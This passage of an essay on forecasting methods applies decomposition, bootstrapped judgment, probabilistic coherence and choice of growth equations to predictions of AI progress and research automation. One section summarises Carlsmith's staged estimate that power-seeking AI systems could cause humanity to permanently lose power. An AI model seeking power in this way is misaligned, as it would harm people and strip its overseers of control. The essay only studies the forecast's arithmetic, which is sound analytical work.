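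Splitting an event into its components tends to raise the total probability people give it, even when their estimate for the whole is already too high, because it reminds them of possibilities and makes each one more vivid. In one study, students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes at 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. But listing accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately also raised their total from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%.

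A forecaster who lists ten ways AI progress could stall will therefore tend to judge a stall more likely than one who considers "a stall" as a whole. Similarly, listing ten routes to rapid progress will tend to make rapid progress seem more likely. Listing both in equal detail at least avoids favouring one outcome.

### Chains of steps

The effect tends to reverse when every item on the list has to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Giving Trump an even chance at each one produced a probability of about 2%, but he won the nomination.

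Multiplying the steps together is valid, because the probability that several things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Yudkowsky objected to the numbers people put into the calculation. They forget that a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought, and should be given much better odds on the sixth. They are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95%, yet six steps at 80% multiply to only 26%. They also overlook ways of reaching the end that skip a step.

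Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. In 1973, Maya Bar-Hillel found evidence of an opposite error, in which people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all occur when they judge the combination as a whole. If a chain gives a lower number than intuition, either could be wrong.

The best-known staged forecast about AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report for Open Philanthropy in 2021 on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true:

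- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build it: 80%.
- It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but are still attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very great damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
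- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%, but it changes a lot if the probabilities all shift slightly in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2%. Few people could say whether their probability for such a premise is 40% or 50%.

Carlsmith acknowledged that arguments with many steps carry this risk, but thought the answer was to take care with the numbers and keep the steps, which let critics point to the premise they reject. Because each probability assumes the earlier premises, the format also prompts the forecaster to update along the way, though the forecaster may still update too little. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, which requires only a modest change at each step.

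The objection about skipped steps is weaker here because Carlsmith was estimating the risk from one particular route. Readers would be wrong to take his 5% as the total risk from AI.

### From almanacs to an event without precedent

The largest experimental gains came on questions with answers in the millions or billions. The number of years until AI can do all coding is a small number by comparison, so on MacGregor and Armstrong's evidence, decomposition would do little good or some harm. The two questions on which decomposition did worst resemble models of AI progress, because people had to calculate a modest answer from parts that included a very large number.

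Unlike those questions, models of AI progress usually turn the large number into a count of doublings, which shrinks the errors. Kokotajlo's range for the task length that would suffice, from one month to a hundred years, is roughly ten doublings, or about three years at the doubling time that Faisal reports. But if the doubling time rises to a year, the same range covers a decade.

Almanac questions also usually have some parts that people know well, whereas an AI model typically combines a few measured trends with a threshold that nobody has observed. *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, a study of forecasts from past data, suggests testing each part by forecasting figures that the forecaster has set aside. Modellers can do this for the growth of time horizons or the price of computation. They can't do it for the threshold, so good results on the other parts don't show that the whole forecast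 is accurate.

The breakdown itself is also less certain in AI forecasts than in these experiments. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) points out that earlier experimenters had supplied the formula, and that for most almanac questions the formula is true by definition. Film sales, for example, equal the number of users times the film each one buys. But an AI forecast may rely on a formula such as "full automation arrives when the time horizon reaches a certain length", which is a claim about the world and may be false. Henrion and colleagues found that people's own breakdowns did as well as the researchers', but they tested ordinary quantities, where it is easier to see whether a breakdown makes sense.

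The arithmetic of errors applies to forecasts of AI progress because it doesn't depend on the subject. The effects of lists probably apply too, since they come from what people call to mind and occur whether or not anyone knows the answer. The size of the improvement does not carry over, so there is no reason to expect a model of AI progress to cut a forecaster's error by 42%, or by any other figure from these experiments.

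MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a check that forecasters could adapt. One group would give a date directly, and another would give only the inputs, from which the organisers would calculate a date for each person. If the calculated dates are more scattered than the direct ones, the parts are harder to judge than the whole, and MacGregor and Armstrong would use the direct guesses. If the calculated dates are less scattered, that would be only a weak reason to prefer the model, because people who have read the same forecasts can agree on a wrong date.

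## Whether making judgments consistent makes them more accurate

Splitting a forecast into parts adds new guesses. A more modest use of calculation is to remove inconsistencies from the judgments a person has already made. Psychologists have studied this for over fifty years, and their best result is that a formula built only from someone's judgments is often more accurate than that person.

### Formulas that imitate a judge

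In the method, called judgmental bootstrapping, a judge first rates many cases, such as patients or job applicants, using the same few numerical facts about each. A researcher then runs a regression to find the weights on those facts that best reproduce the ratings, and uses the weighted sum in place of the judge. The regression never uses the true outcomes, so the formula contains no information about the cases beyond what the judge supplied.

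Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, built formulas to imitate the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg compared the psychologists' and formulas' ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses, measuring accuracy by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average formula slightly higher, at 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate.

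Later reviews found the same pattern across many tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 sets of results from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the formulas' was 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from each study's summary statistics, and they warn that only a test on new cases can really validate a formula.

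The gain may be much smaller for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people could learn from feedback, because people making real decisions rarely get any. Formulas were more accurate in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which could easily be due to chance. There was no gain in four weather-forecasting tasks. Correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error raised the overall estimate to 0.23, so the size of the effect is rather uncertain.

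### Why the formula does better

The formula always gives the same answer for the same questionnaire, but a psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate it differently on Monday and on Friday. This random variation can only make the psychologist's ratings less accurate.

An equation separates this noise from everything else that affects a judge's accuracy, r:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

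Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the facts. G measures how closely the judge's own weighted sum agrees with that best one, and Rₛ measures how consistently the judge follows their own. C measures whether the judge's departures from their weighted sum reflect something real, such as a combination of scores that means more than either score alone. The formula always follows the judge's weighted sum, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

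For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which multiply to give the formula's accuracy of 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency (an Rₛ of 0.77) cut that to about 0.24, and insight (a C of 0.08) raised it to just under 0.29. The formula discards both the noise and the insight, and here the noise lowered accuracy more than the insight raised it. In one group of 181 patients, the insight outweighed the noise, and the psychologists scored 0.20 and their formulas 0.13.

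If the formula captures a judge's expertise, the judge's own weights should do better than arbitrary ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this by Dawes and a colleague. For each of five datasets, they made 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each fact counted. They also tried giving every fact the same weight.

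| What people predicted | Judges | Judges' formulas | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

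Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than either. Most of the judges' useful knowledge was about which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. In another study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the features they had recorded did.

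Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found much the same in hiring. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities and then given each candidate an overall rating. Combining the seven ratings with random weights, using the same weights for every candidate, reliably predicted job performance better than the overall ratings did. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range that Yu and Kuncel got by drawing new random weights for each candidate.

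Averaging several people's judgments can also remove noise, as a formula does. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average scored 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings scored slightly less, at 0.33. Averaging the forecasts of several competent forecasters may therefore improve accuracy as much as modelling one of them.

The researcher's choices can also decide the result. In the one published exception that Dawes knew of, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers did better than their formulas. Goldberg then rescaled some of the financial ratios because their distributions were very lopsided. When he refitted the formulas, 72% of them did better than the officers.

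### Probabilities that contradict one another

Bootstrapping makes a person treat similar cases alike, whereas coherence requires a person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will do all coding by 2030 and, on another day, a 40% chance that it will do so by 2035. These forecasts are incoherent, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035. The smallest correction that makes them coherent moves both to 50%. The table shows the sum of the two forecasts' squared errors, so lower is better.

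| When AI can do all coding | 60% and 40% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Between 2030 and 2035 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Later or never | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that any incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome. No other set beats a coherent set in every outcome. Bruno de Finetti had already studied the case of squared errors, and the newer proof covers every continuous scoring rule under which people do best by stating their real probabilities.

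The theorem guarantees an improvement without any knowledge of the world, but the guaranteed improvement is often small. With squared errors, it is the sum of the squared changes, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The theorem also doesn't show that coherent forecasts are generally more accurate than incoherent ones. Giving 0% to both dates is coherent, but it scores 2, the worst possible total, if AI does all coding by 2030.

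### Correcting forecasters, or trusting them less

People's probability judgments are often incoherent. Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, asked college students for the chances of various weather events, alone and in combination, and none gave coherent answers. Averaging several people's judgments doesn't necessarily remove the incoherence. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give the example of a judge who puts one event at 95%, another at 0% and the chance of both at 60%. Averaging this judge's estimates with those of two coherent judges gives 10% for the second event and 27% for both, which is still impossible because the chance of both events can't exceed the chance of either one.

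Their method finds the coherent probabilities closest to the whole panel's estimates, by minimising the sum of squared changes. It also works when some people skip some questions. The exact calculation is too slow for thousands of related events, so they split the events into small groups and correct each group in turn until the probabilities settle. The follow-up paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), tested this approach on real forecasts and found accuracy gains competitive with those of rival methods.

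A group can also give less weight to people whose own answers contradict one another. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), by Karvetski and colleagues, first corrects each person's answers to make them coherent, then weights people by how coherent their original answers were. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%, though the typical gain was smaller. One advantage of the method is that it works without a record of past accuracy, which forecasters of unprecedented events don't have.

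In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a similar test with intelligence analysts, who worked on a puzzle whose right answers could be calculated. Analysts who had just learned a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than the others. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%. Averaging alone would have reduced the error, so the improvement wasn't all due to making the probabilities consistent.

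People with good forecasting records also tend to make more coherent judgments. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, found that "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events, matched or outperformed other forecasters and students on tests of coherence. This may be because careful people do well at both. If so, coherence helps others decide whom to trust, but a careless forecaster won't gain as much accuracy by making the numbers consistent afterwards.

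### 2047 or 2116

AI forecasts contain contradictions much larger than a few percentage points. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of all occupations. The AI Futures Project cites this gap as one reason it makes its own forecasts instead of relying on experts.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. The respondents' forecast for all occupations was 69 years later than their forecast for all tasks. Different researchers, chosen at random, answered each question, so the gap doesn't show that any particular person believed both. But large random groups from the same population should not differ by 69 years unless the questions themselves changed the answers. One possible cause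 is that the question about all occupations followed questions about several specific jobs, which may have reminded people of obstacles.

Anyone who built an explicit model would have to reconcile the two dates. They would estimate when machines could do each task, and the date for an occupation would be the date of its last task, plus any delay before machines could do the whole job. A modeller who accepted 2047 for the tasks could keep 2116 for the occupations only by assuming a delay of about 69 years, and they would need a reason for it. Laws and customs wouldn't justify the delay, though they might well keep people in some jobs that long, because the survey asked when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. The modeller might instead realise that "every task" had made them think mainly of office work, and move the 2047 date later. Or they might decide that they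 had never really thought about the occupations question, and bring the 2116 date forward.

The researchers surveyed also gave very different forecasts depending on whether the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. A model's answers to these two questions can't conflict, because both come from a single curve of probability over time.

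An automatic correction would pull the 2047 and 2116 forecasts towards each other, which is sensible if both contain random errors. But if 2116 came from a misreading, the correction would make the better forecast worse by moving it towards the mistaken one. A researcher who answered 2116 to both questions would have been consistent but, given how fast AI has improved since 2023, probably further from the truth than one who gave the inconsistent answers 2047 and 2116.

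### From many patients to a single date

The psychologists in these studies judged hundreds of similar patients, and researchers could look up the diagnoses. AI will automate research only once, so nobody has earlier cases to fit a forecaster's weights to. The people who build AI models choose the inputs and equations themselves, so their models are not really bootstrapped, and the evidence for bootstrapping supports them only by analogy.

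Forecasters could bring the analogy closer by judging invented cases. An organiser might write 60 descriptions of the state of AI, each with a different time horizon, doubling time, level of investment and uplift, and ask a forecaster how many years away the full automation of coding is in each. Asking about ten of them again a month later would show how much of the forecaster's opinion is noise. A formula fitted to the answers could then produce a forecast from today's figures. Armstrong's review *Judgmental Bootstrapping* recommends the method for complex questions on which experts' judgments are unreliable but have some validity. The repeated cases would measure the unreliability, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone's judgments about when such AI will arrive have some validity.

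A more basic problem is that most of these studies measured correlation, which ignores errors that are the same in every case. A judge who places every event exactly ten years too late gets a perfect correlation of 1, and a formula fitted to that judge's answers will also be ten years late. This hardly matters to a university picking the best applicants, because it only needs them in the right order. But a forecast of when AI will automate research is useless if its dates are badly wrong, even if it has the order of events right.

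The finding that weights hardly matter doesn't apply to AI models either. Dawes added up facts that were each known to raise or lower the prediction, and moderate changes to the weights barely altered the ranking. AI models multiply and compound their inputs, so halving an assumed doubling time can halve the predicted time to a milestone.

A forecaster who follows a model may also lose real insight, as Goldberg's formulas did with those 181 patients. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo described how the model conflicted with his intuition that full automation of coding was no more than five years away. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later, mostly following the model, but he still gave the intuition some weight because it had served him well for a decade. If his colleagues' later forecast of full research automation during 2027 is even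 roughly right, his intuition was better than the model. One case isn't enough to show which to trust, but forecasters could eventually find out by recording both numbers whenever they conflict, including on small questions that resolve within months.

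## How the choice of equation acts as an unstated guess

The formulas that imitated psychologists were all weighted sums, which are so insensitive to their weights that random ones did about as well as the judges' own. Modellers of AI progress choose among equations that behave very differently, and the choice can matter more than any single number. Yet it rarely appears among the listed assumptions. A typical model comes with a table that gives a best guess and a range for each parameter, such as a growth rate, but the equation appears in the text or code without a range of alternatives. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a new growth rate for every run but usually keeps the same equation, so the spread of results doesn't reflect uncertainty about the equation.

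In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wrote that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. When he replaced his preferred superexponential curve for time horizons with an exponential one and kept his other numbers the same, his forecast for the full automation of coding moved back five years, to 2034. But he wasn't sure the other numbers should stay the same, because the exponential curve implied a different reading of what a time horizon measures, so full automation might require a different time horizon.

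### Three curves through the same past

Suppose a quantity y stands at 1 today and is growing at 10% a year. On an exponential curve, the growth rate never changes. On a logistic curve, it falls as y approaches a ceiling K. On a hyperbolic curve, it rises as y gets bigger:

- Exponential: dy/dt = ry
- Logistic: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)
- Hyperbolic: dy/dt = ry^(1+b), with b above 0

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in 1/(b × today's growth rate) years. If b is 0.2, that is 50 years, and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into those 50 years.

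| Curve | 10 years ago | Today | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 50 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 15 | 33 |
| Exponential | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 90 |
| Hyperbolic, b = 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 | 3.1 | 98 | 100,000 |

Ten years ago the curves were within about 10% of one another, so a decade of rough measurements could support any of them.

Trends in AI have the same ambiguity. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that AI's steady improvement has depended on exponentially growing inputs, such as training computation, which Epoch AI estimates has doubled every six months. Sustaining that growth gets ever harder, which is a reason to expect progress to slow, though AI's help with research is a reason to expect it to speed up.

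The choice of equation can depend on how far back the data go, so more data doesn't necessarily settle it. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of total world output has sped up greatly over 10,000 years. A modeller will probably choose an exponential curve if the data start in 1870 and a hyperbolic one if they start 10,000 years ago. Davidson also argues in this Open Philanthropy report that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another acceleration.

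*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world output, which rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The curve fitted remarkably well and reached infinity in 2047. Roodman then added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, hoping that this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, the model gave a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of never reaching infinity, and a 95% range for the date of 16 years either side of 2047.

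These figures allow for random events and errors in fitting the curve but, as a footnote explains, not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance of that has reason to disregard the 1 in 10⁶⁹. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had already fitted the same kind of curve to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. But its growth rate peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote.

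Roodman tested his equation by fitting it only to data from before a given date and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low relative to them. So the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the equation suggests, and recent growth has been slower than it suggests.

The economists' usual prediction of steady growth also depends on a choice of equation. Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvesting the output adds to labour, capital and skills. If technology stays fixed, output over successive generations is 1, 2, 4 and 8. If reinvestment improves technology too, output is 1, 4, 36 and 1,764. The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this explosive growth because,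 in Roodman's words, Solow "built the desired outcome of constant growth into his model" by having technology improve at a constant rate regardless of how rich the economy is.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that growth is unstable and could go sharply up or down, a conclusion that is easier to defend than the date. He doesn't expect infinite output, because the time innovations take to spread is enough to prevent it. When he added exhaustible natural resources to the model, the explosion turned into a collapse.

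### How far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

AI research needs labour, from people or from AI, and computing power for experiments. If AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the computing power stays fixed, how much faster does research go? Modellers often answer with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, is constant:

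Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is computing power, L is labour and α is the weight on computing power. A higher ρ means that labour can replace computing power more easily. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements, like left and right shoes, when it is below 1. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches K^α × L^(1−α), known as Cobb-Douglas.

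Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5), K is 1 and L is 100. If ρ is 0.5, L^ρ is 10, the average of 1 and 10 is 5.5, and squaring that gives an output of about 30. If ρ is −2, L^ρ is 0.0001, the average is almost exactly 0.5, and raising that to the power −1/2 gives an output of only 1.4. The table shows how many times faster research goes with more labour.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
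|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 46 | 102 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A modeller who uses Cobb-Douglas assumes that ρ is exactly 0, even though ρ doesn't appear in the parameter table. Listing ρ as a parameter still involves assuming that it stays the same however much labour there is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports economists' estimates of ρ ranging from −1.2 to −0.15. These estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula over the range that AI might cover.

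Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop AI research from accelerating. With equal weights, that ρ limits research to about six times its present speed. Forethought finds a limit below ten times implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. It therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But in interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If "abundant" means unlimited, that implies a ρ between −1 and about −0.23. All of these are guesses, but a tenfold speed-up is easier for a researcher to picture than a ρ of −0.3.

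Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. Their model of progress in algorithms is

dA/dt = θA^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant and F is the formula above. φ represents whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ represents how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They assumed that AI could fully replace human researchers, and asked when progress would keep accelerating without more chips. If σ is above 1, φ + λ has to exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

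Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company responds by buying computing power instead of hiring, the more easily computing power must substitute for researchers. They estimated an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58, which made the two look like strong substitutes. They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the inputs looked like almost perfect complements. The same 27 observations therefore supported opposite answers about whether AI research could take off without more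 chips.

The data were also limited. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, although the second estimate depends on how that number changed. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. But when they calculated the price of computation differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to it to be sure which side the true value is on.

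Forethought argues against the idea that large experiments are the bottleneck. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't. The question is open, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists experiments as a possible bottleneck.

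Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, and Eli Lifland have disagreed about whether Cobb-Douglas is good enough. The AI Futures Model has a median ρ of −0.15, with a plausible range that includes 0. Kwa chose Cobb-Douglas for a smaller model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, and asked Lifland why the larger model didn't use it too. By Kwa's account, Lifland answered that Cobb-Douglas implausibly gives infinite progress when computing power is infinite and labour is fixed. Kwa found this less implausible, because he thought developers with infinite computing power might reach superintelligence within weeks and then find algorithms in months that would otherwise take humans billions of years. He added that the ratio of labour to computing power changes by only 10 to 100 times over the forecast period, so the choice hardly affects the results.

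The table supports Kwa at the lower end of that range, where Cobb-Douglas gives 3.2 and a ρ of −0.15 gives 2.9. At 100 times the labour, they give 10 and 6.8, a difference that is harder to ignore. The ratio of labour to computing power also stays this low partly because AI never takes over all of the work in Kwa's model. If it could, as in the AI Futures Model, labour might outgrow computing power by much more.

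### Whether AI can ever do all of the work

Both models use a logistic curve for the share of work that AI can automate, but the curves level off at different heights. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks levels off at 105% by default. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the extra five points ensure that the curve crosses 100% at some finite level of effective compute, after which people have no coding left to do. METR's note on the smaller model calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary". Kwa's own curve, which covers all AI research and development, approaches 100% without reaching it.

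Five percentage points may seem a small difference, but the speed of research depends on how much work is left for people. Suppose AI does its share of the tasks almost instantly, and people spend all their time on the rest. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law. That is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, and there is no limit at 100%. Now take two curves that differ only in their ceilings:

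f = 1.05/(1 + e^(−x)) and f = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x rises with the logarithm of effective compute. The first curve crosses 100% when x is about 3. At that point the second has reached only 95%, so people still do the rest of the tasks, which limits the speed-up to about 21 times.

Kwa chose the lower ceiling to be conservative. It also matches his intuition that, once AI does most of the work, each further gain in ability automates a constant fraction of what remains. If AI will one day be able to do everything a researcher does, this curve must eventually be wrong, though it could still be accurate for years. It can't be used to predict when full automation will happen, so Kwa forecasts 99% automation instead.

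In the AI Futures Model, the forecasters get the effective compute that full automation requires by extending the trend in time horizons, then make the automation curve pass through 100% at that level of compute. The curve's 105% ceiling therefore doesn't set the date of full automation either. It mostly affects how much AI speeds up the work before then.

Economists often make an assumption that slows growth even more. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that machines are slow to improve at are weak links that hold back the whole economy, however fast the others improve. Coey writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that their paper suggests output will be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks that taking weak links seriously explains most of the gap between economists and AI optimists. If so, better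 measurements of today's AI won't bring the two sides much closer until they agree on how its abilities combine with the rest of the economy.

### Testing an equation

The most direct test is to repeat the calculation with different equations. Kwa (2026) did this to estimate how much more research each person at Anthropic was getting done, after the company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. With those assumptions, a Cobb-Douglas equation gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83. When he varied the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work from 0.5 to 2, the estimate ranged only from 2.75 to 2.91.

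The estimate moved so little because researchers can change how they spend their time. If code is of little use without more of the other work, they will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. A fivefold speed-up is enough if code can replace much of the other work, because they will then spend more time coding. The larger speed-up in the first case nearly offsets the lower usefulness of the extra code. Code and the other work can't be perfect complements here, because the amount of code could then only have doubled.

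Kwa notes that the cancellation is a coincidence that works best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. If Anthropic had instead reported that AI made coding eight times faster per hour, the same formula would give an uplift of 2.2 with an elasticity of 0.5, and 4.5 with an elasticity of 2. Whether the elasticity matters therefore depends on the quantity measured as well as the equation. In Kwa's case, the data were the bigger worry. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, which he considers possible, the uplift falls to around 2.

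Extreme values are another good test, as in Lifland's objection to infinite computing power. The formula treats labour and computing power alike, so the limits in the table also apply to adding computing power while labour stays fixed. If ρ were −2, a laboratory with a fixed staff could never work more than 1.4 times as fast, however many chips it bought. That is hard to reconcile with how much laboratories spend on chips.

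An equation can also make some outcomes impossible. Solow's model can't produce an explosion, Roodman's almost can't avoid one, and Kwa's can't reach full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that its model covers only how far AI labour can replace human labour, and so can't describe a shortage of computing power that stops an explosion. If a forecaster reports that something never happened in ten thousand simulations, it helps to check whether the model allowed it to happen.

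When several equations survive these tests, a forecaster can run the model with each and combine the results, preferably by averaging probabilities rather than quantities. If the three growth curves in the first table are equally likely, the average value in 45 years is about 33,000, nearly all of it from the hyperbolic curve. But two of the three have passed 50 by then, so the chance of passing 50 is two-thirds, and no single curve dominates that result. The weights are still guesses, although tests like Roodman's can inform them. An equation that nobody thought of gets no weight, much like the missing branches of a fault tree.

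Forecasters who avoid equations still make assumptions about the shape of a curve. Kokotajlo's feeling that full coding automation was at most five years away rested partly on how much progress there had been in the previous five, and that reasoning works only if progress doesn't slow down much. Such assumptions are easier to test in an equation. Lifland found a flaw in Cobb-Douglas by trying extreme values, which is hard to do with a feeling. On the AI Futures Model's website, anyone who disagrees with the superexponential curve can switch to an exponential or something slower and see the new date.

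That defence depends on how closely readers inspect the model, and most will question a number in a table long before an equation in an appendix. Modellers could make the equations easier to check by listing each one in the parameter table, next to its main alternative and the date the model would predict with that alternative.

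## How to find the inputs that decide the answer

A table of a model's equations and numbers shows what the modeller put in, but not which of them determine the forecast date. Often a few inputs matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all. Sensitivity analysis identifies the influential inputs, and an audit then compares their influence with the evidence for them.

A very small invented model is enough to show both the method and how it goes wrong. Suppose AI needs G more orders of magnitude of effective compute to reach some milestone, and gains R orders of magnitude a year. The wait in years is

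T = G / R

The gap G is between 9 and 15, with a central guess of 12. The rate R is between 0.4 and 1.0, with a central guess of 0.6, which means effective compute grows about fourfold a year. The central guesses give 12/0.6, or 20 years.

### List every input and mark its basis

The numbers in a published table are easy to list, but it takes more effort to find the constants in the code, the assumed growth of chip supply or staff, the equations, the definition of the milestone and any adjustment the author makes at the end. The small model has two obvious inputs and at least two others: the assumption in its equation that the rate never changes, and the final adjustment, which a forecaster sets to zero by reporting the result of "20 years" unchanged.

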